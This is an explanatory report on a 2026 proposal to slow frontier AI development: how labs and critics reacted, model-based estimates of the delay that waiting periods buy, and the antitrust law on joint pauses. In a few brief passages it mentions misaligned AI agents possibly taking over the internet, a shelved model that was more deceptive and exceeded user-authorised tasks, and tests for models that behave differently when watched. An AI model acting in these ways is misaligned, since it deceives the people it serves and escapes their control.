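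*Pacing the Frontier*, which employees of AI companies signed in July, called on the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. It did not ask any company to slow down. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would create "common knowledge" that the industry might need to coordinate. He also wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

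The break-in at Hugging Face that month made the idea more urgent. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He said afterwards that the industry might have to pace development so that society could "harden" against new capabilities.

Amodei gave the same incident as one of two reasons for his September essay. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned group of AI agents could take over the entire internet. His other reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

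He also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any serious extent, so safety researchers would have had little to study. He thinks a pause would be much more useful with current models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

### Amodei's three steps

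The first step is for every frontier lab to admit embedded outside evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do without waiting for anyone else.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult and need government support.

In the third step, the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes how Amodei ranked the possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Getting rival states to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still.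 He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

The steps can happen in any order, but the second depends heavily on the third. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by the length of American companies' lead over China's, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed any further. If that lead is shorter than the year or two he wants, the companies cannot gain all of that time by agreeing among themselves.

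The essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington on Saturday 12 September. Berkowitz records that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the lab SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, although he had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

None of them named a rate of progress, a date or a condition for slowing down. The endorsements may have made each company a little more confident about the others' intentions, which is all the first version of the two-lab game requires. If a lab would still gain by racing alone, as in the second version, a supportive post does not change what the lab should do. Altman did announce one decision with a real cost that weekend, which was that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

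### Three kinds of doubt

Within days, ABC News listed President Trump's opposition and the White House's wish to keep its lead over China among the obstacles. David Sacks, a former Trump official, also argued that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election trick.

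Other critics thought that Amodei had identified a real problem but was the wrong person to solve it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with him that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. But Anthropic was winning that race, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to go public, which it did in November. In a summary of his argument, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he writes that Amodei was very concerned but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

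A leading company can gain from a slowdown that keeps everyone in the same order. Musk's support is a little surprising, then, because his lab was behind and would have stayed behind. But a company that is behind also gains if only the leaders slow down, so self-interest can explain almost any endorsement. Endorsements are therefore poor evidence of motive, and the companies' later decisions are better evidence.

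The third group of critics thought the plan was far too weak. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he recalls first likening Amodei's proposal to slowing to about 50, although in his view the driver ought to stop. He later decided that 85 was a fairer figure.

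### What the companies did next

OpenAI was the first to hold back a model. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI gave up a product for safety reasons, as Sacks had dared it to do, but it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only about a month longer for a new model.

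On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on what he calls "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), although the White House was considering whether to give it legal force (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei nevertheless counts it as progress towards his first step because it encourages evaluation by outsiders, but it does not advance his second.

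Talks with China produced a similarly limited result. In September, around the time of a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline only helps the two countries tell each other when something has gone wrong. Even the easiest of Amodei's proposed agreements, a ban on certain uses, would restrict what they do.

The leading labs kept releasing models in the meantime. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks by Artificial Analysis's count. By then Anthropic had also promised that by 15 January 2027 it would publish either a policy framework on the pace of development or its reasons for not publishing one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports the thinking behind this goal, which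 is that rules against releasing dangerous models may not be enough if research itself moves too fast.

On 30 November, in his second essay, Amodei announced steps Anthropic was taking on its own. It had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It had also postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment work. No security incident had forced the delay.

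Under Amodei's third measure, an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He wants a law to set a much longer wait for every frontier lab, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a government agency extend it.

### How much time the pledges would buy

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Comparing the delay with that gap is a fair way to judge how much ground Anthropic could lose. It gives little indication of how much later dangerous AI would arrive, because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait and its rivals have not promised a similar delay.

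Two analyses estimate the second quantity. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, both use the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research speeds up once AI does most of it. They measure delays to different milestones:

| Measure | Lifland's estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
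|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | not covered |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Fully automated AI research arrives about 2 weeks later; automation of nearly all office work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (60 to 90 days for Lifland) | About 2 months later; about 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

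A 60-day wait can cause a delay of more than 60 days because it applies to each model in turn, and slower research on one model postpones the next. But the delay is not much longer, because researchers can keep using their previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström supposes that Anthropic might need six more generations of models to reach the dangerous stage. If each 14-day wait added its full length, the six waits would add up to 84 days.

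None of these figures comes close to the year or two Amodei hoped for. On Gould and Bostock's numbers, each day of waiting delays superintelligence by 2.6 days if the wait is 14 days, but by only 2.1 days if it is 60. Even at the higher ratio, delaying it by a year would require waiting about 140 days for every model, and the ratio seems to fall as the wait gets longer.

The two analyses rely on the same model, so they are not independent, and Lifland stresses that his figures are uncertain. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. But his assumptions favor the longer wait, since he has it beginning in January 2027 and applying to every small improvement. Anthropic's pledge covers only models that Anthropic judges to advance the frontier.

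Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei is about whether a slowdown of one or two years would be enough to make AI systems safe. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", and expects the right choices to make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slower progress, far more than America's lead over China allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind.

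Both men want legislation. Amodei proposes a US law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would include the waiting period and a way to control the pace of frontier development. To control the pace, the government could block the training or use of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. Lifland thinks caps on the computing power used for AI research would work better, since regulators cannot yet reliably judge whether a model is safe enough.

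Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026) supports both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but doubts the strategy behind them. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead so that it can pull other companies towards safer practices, and Mowshowitz thinks this also encourages them to race towards superintelligence.

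### What American law lets competitors do together

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, forbids every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most such agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal per se, whatever the companies' justification. A joint pause would, on its face, be an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

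Chipmakers planned research together under a more lenient law, the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which gives companies three protections. Courts must judge a joint research venture by the rule of reason, so it cannot be illegal per se. If the members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing their agreement, anyone who successfully sues them over the disclosed research can recover only actual damages, instead of the triple damages usual in private antitrust cases. Finally, members can recover their legal fees if someone brings a frivolous case against them.

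The difference in damages can be large. Suppose an agreement costs each of 10 million subscribers $60, or $600 million in total. In an ordinary antitrust case they could recover $1.8 billion, but from a registered research venture they could recover $600 million plus interest and legal costs. The venture is still subject to antitrust law. A court can find that it harms competition more than it helps, and the government can sue to stop it.

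SEMATECH registered under the Act, and the roadmaps fitted the Act's definition of joint research, which includes collecting, exchanging and analysing research information. The roadmaps did not need registration to benefit from the rule of reason, since registration affects only the damages. The Act does not protect competitors who exchange cost or price information that is not reasonably needed for the research. The roadmaps' cost row came closest to this limit, but it gave an industry-wide target and did not reveal what any company was paying.

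The roadmaps would also have been easy to defend under the rule of reason. They left each company free to decide what to make and when to sell it, and their purpose was to produce better chips sooner and more cheaply. A company defending a slowdown would have to argue that customers were better off with fewer new products.

The Act also does not cover two kinds of promise that a pacing agreement would probably need. Members of a protected venture generally cannot restrict one another's sales of products. They also cannot limit one another's research outside the venture, unless the limit is reasonably necessary to prevent misuse of a member's proprietary information or the venture's results. Labs could therefore study a technology's dangers together under the Act, but it would not protect an agreement not to build that technology.

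### Two cases against carmakers

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association over pollution controls. The companies had agreed in the 1950s to share their patents on pollution-control devices without charging royalties. The government alleged that they had used this arrangement to avoid competing, and had agreed to install new devices only on common dates. It alleged, for example, that they could have fitted a device that reduces fumes from the engine's crankcase to 1962 models nationwide, but agreed to wait until 1963.

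The carmakers settled later in 1969 without admitting guilt. They accepted a court order that barred them from conspiring to hold back the development or installation of pollution controls. They also had to license their existing patents on the devices without royalties.

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, decided a similar case in July 2021. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had held technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust with AdBlue, a liquid that cars carry in a separate tank. From 2009 to 2014 they coordinated the size of these tanks and how far a car should go between refills, and they exchanged estimates of AdBlue use. They thus avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it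 had revealed the cartel.

The case was the first in which the Commission treated collusion on technical development alone as a cartel, with no agreement on prices or market shares. But it did not object to the companies designing a common filler neck, discussing quality standards for AdBlue or developing a software platform for dosing it.

In both cases, the companies held back a technology that protected the public. AI labs would be holding back a technology they consider dangerous, so a court might be more sympathetic. Felstead allows for this, since many of the people at risk from AI are not customers of any lab. But a good motive may not be enough. In 1978 engineers told the Supreme Court that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, and the court rejected this as an attack on "the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A lab would have to persuade a court that it was not merely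 another industry claiming that competition is bad for quality.

### Three agreements the labs could make

The law would treat a shared roadmap very differently depending on what the labs promised:

| Agreement | Closest precedent | Position in US law |
|---|---|---|
| Shared safety research plan | SEMATECH's joint research | Rule of reason, with lower damages if registered |
| Shared capability forecast | The chip roadmaps' tables | Probably the rule of reason, if the labs promise nothing about their own products |
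| Shared release schedule | The carmakers' common installation dates | Outside the 1984 Act and possibly illegal per se |

A shared safety research plan is the easiest to defend. Labs could jointly develop a test for models that behave differently when someone is watching, publish it and register the project. They would face legal trouble if they also agreed to hold back better protections until every lab was ready, as the carmakers allegedly did with their devices. The plan should therefore set minimum standards that any lab is free to exceed. European law is somewhat stricter, because it automatically exempts joint research between competitors only if their combined market share is no more than 25 per cent. The leading labs together probably exceed that, so they would have to show that their project qualified on its merits.

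A shared capability forecast carries more risk, because it requires labs to exchange information about the future. If five labs each revealed when they expected to release their next model, each would know how long it could safely wait. The exchange could reduce competition even if nobody proposed a slowdown. The European carmakers reassured one another in much the same way by sharing estimates of AdBlue use. An independent body could reduce the danger by collecting the forecasts in confidence and publishing only a range for the industry, without company names. Such a forecast would resemble the chip roadmaps, but it would do little to show whether any particular lab was slowing down.

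A shared release schedule is the riskiest. Felstead examines a detailed proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the other developers pause work on similar models. They investigate the danger together and resume once they can meet agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how the labs commit themselves:

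- If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is little risk, because section 1 applies only to agreements.
- If each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one lab's failure would still hold back another lab's product, much as a direct agreement would.
- If the labs formally agree to pause together, a court may treat the agreement as an illegal restriction of output.

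Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work also help prove that an agreement exists. Labs would need commitments, notifications, checks and penalties, and each would give a plaintiff evidence. A roadmap without promises is much safer legally, but it gives each lab less reason to trust that its rivals will wait.

### Lawsuits, exemptions and guidance

By 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay and before the labs had signed any agreement, subscribers had filed an antitrust suit claiming that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had coordinated to slow AI development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the allegation that such coordination could harm people who pay for the companies' services. The plaintiffs would have to prove an agreement, and American courts do not infer one merely because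 competitors behave alike. Four public statements of support are weak evidence, particularly when the companies released so many models afterwards. But even a weak case takes time and money to defend, and it gives company lawyers a reason to keep the heads of rival labs apart.

Some senators had already tried to remove the legal obstacle. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that their attempt became more significant as Washington argued about AI safety. Companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration described this request as an attempt to protect the companies from competitors, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls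 the request "a ruse" but supports creating a structure for safety talks.

Altman has said that OpenAI does not need an antitrust exemption before it works on safety. He is right about much of what the companies have done so far. Anthropic could admit evaluators, postpone training and adopt a waiting period without consulting anyone, and OpenAI could shelve a model. Antitrust law is a greater obstacle to Amodei's second step, in which the labs would agree on limits. But fear of falling behind explains better than antitrust law why the labs have not gone further alone, since a company that decides by itself to slow down does not break that law.

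Short of an exemption, the authorities could say more clearly what they will allow. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. By June 2026 they had opened an inquiry into new ones, and several respondents had asked the agencies to protect joint work on AI safety. Felstead wants new guidelines to explain when a court should judge a pause by the rule of reason. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law could already accommodate genuine safety cooperation or whether such cooperation needed special protection.

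A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department intends to challenge it. A favourable answer would help, but neither that nor new guidelines would stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing.

Legislation would solve the antitrust problem most cleanly. If a statute required every developer to stop at a certain capability level, a lab that obeyed would not be conspiring with anyone. The labs can also lobby together for such a statute, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims since 1961, even for laws that would hurt competitors. A mandatory waiting period would be much safer for the labs than a private agreement with the same terms. In June, Felstead thought Congress was unlikely to act soon.

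### Whether a schedule would shut out newcomers

The protection for lobbying is one reason critics such as Sacks worry about regulatory capture. Leading companies could legally ask Congress for rules that they can easily afford to follow and newcomers cannot.

An agreement could favour large companies over small ones simply through the cost of complying. Suppose that audits, evaluators and secure offices cost every lab a hypothetical $20 million a year. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would spend about 0.03 per cent of its annual revenue on compliance, while a new company with annual revenue of $100 million would spend 20 per cent.

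Limits on research could have a similar effect even if they seem to treat companies equally. Suppose a leader has a million chips and uses half of them for research, while a newcomer has 10,000 and uses 90 per cent, because it has few customers to serve. The leader then has about 56 times as many research chips (500,000 against 9,000). If a law capped research at 15 per cent of each company's chips, the leader would have 100 times as many (150,000 against 1,500). A cap on the number of research chips per company, set well above what a newcomer owns, would narrow the gap.

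A waiting period like Amodei's is less open to this objection. It applies to models that advance the frontier, so a company still catching up could use its newest model immediately. If anything, the wait would give newcomers a chance to close the gap with the leaders. The objection is stronger against a private release schedule, because the leading labs would choose the dates and could decide who took part.

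Newcomers could also break a schedule, which was good in the carmakers' case. In 1964 the carmakers told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. Without independent manufacturers, the state had no way to discover that this date was too late. It approved four of their devices, which made controls mandatory on 1966 models, and the carmakers found that they could meet the earlier date with their own equipment.

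An AI company outside a pacing agreement could show in the same way that a delay was unnecessary, but it could also release a system that the others had held back for good reason. To prevent such a release, the agreement would eventually have to cover any newcomer that reached the frontier. The newcomer would then have to follow dates set by its established rivals, unless a public authority set them instead.
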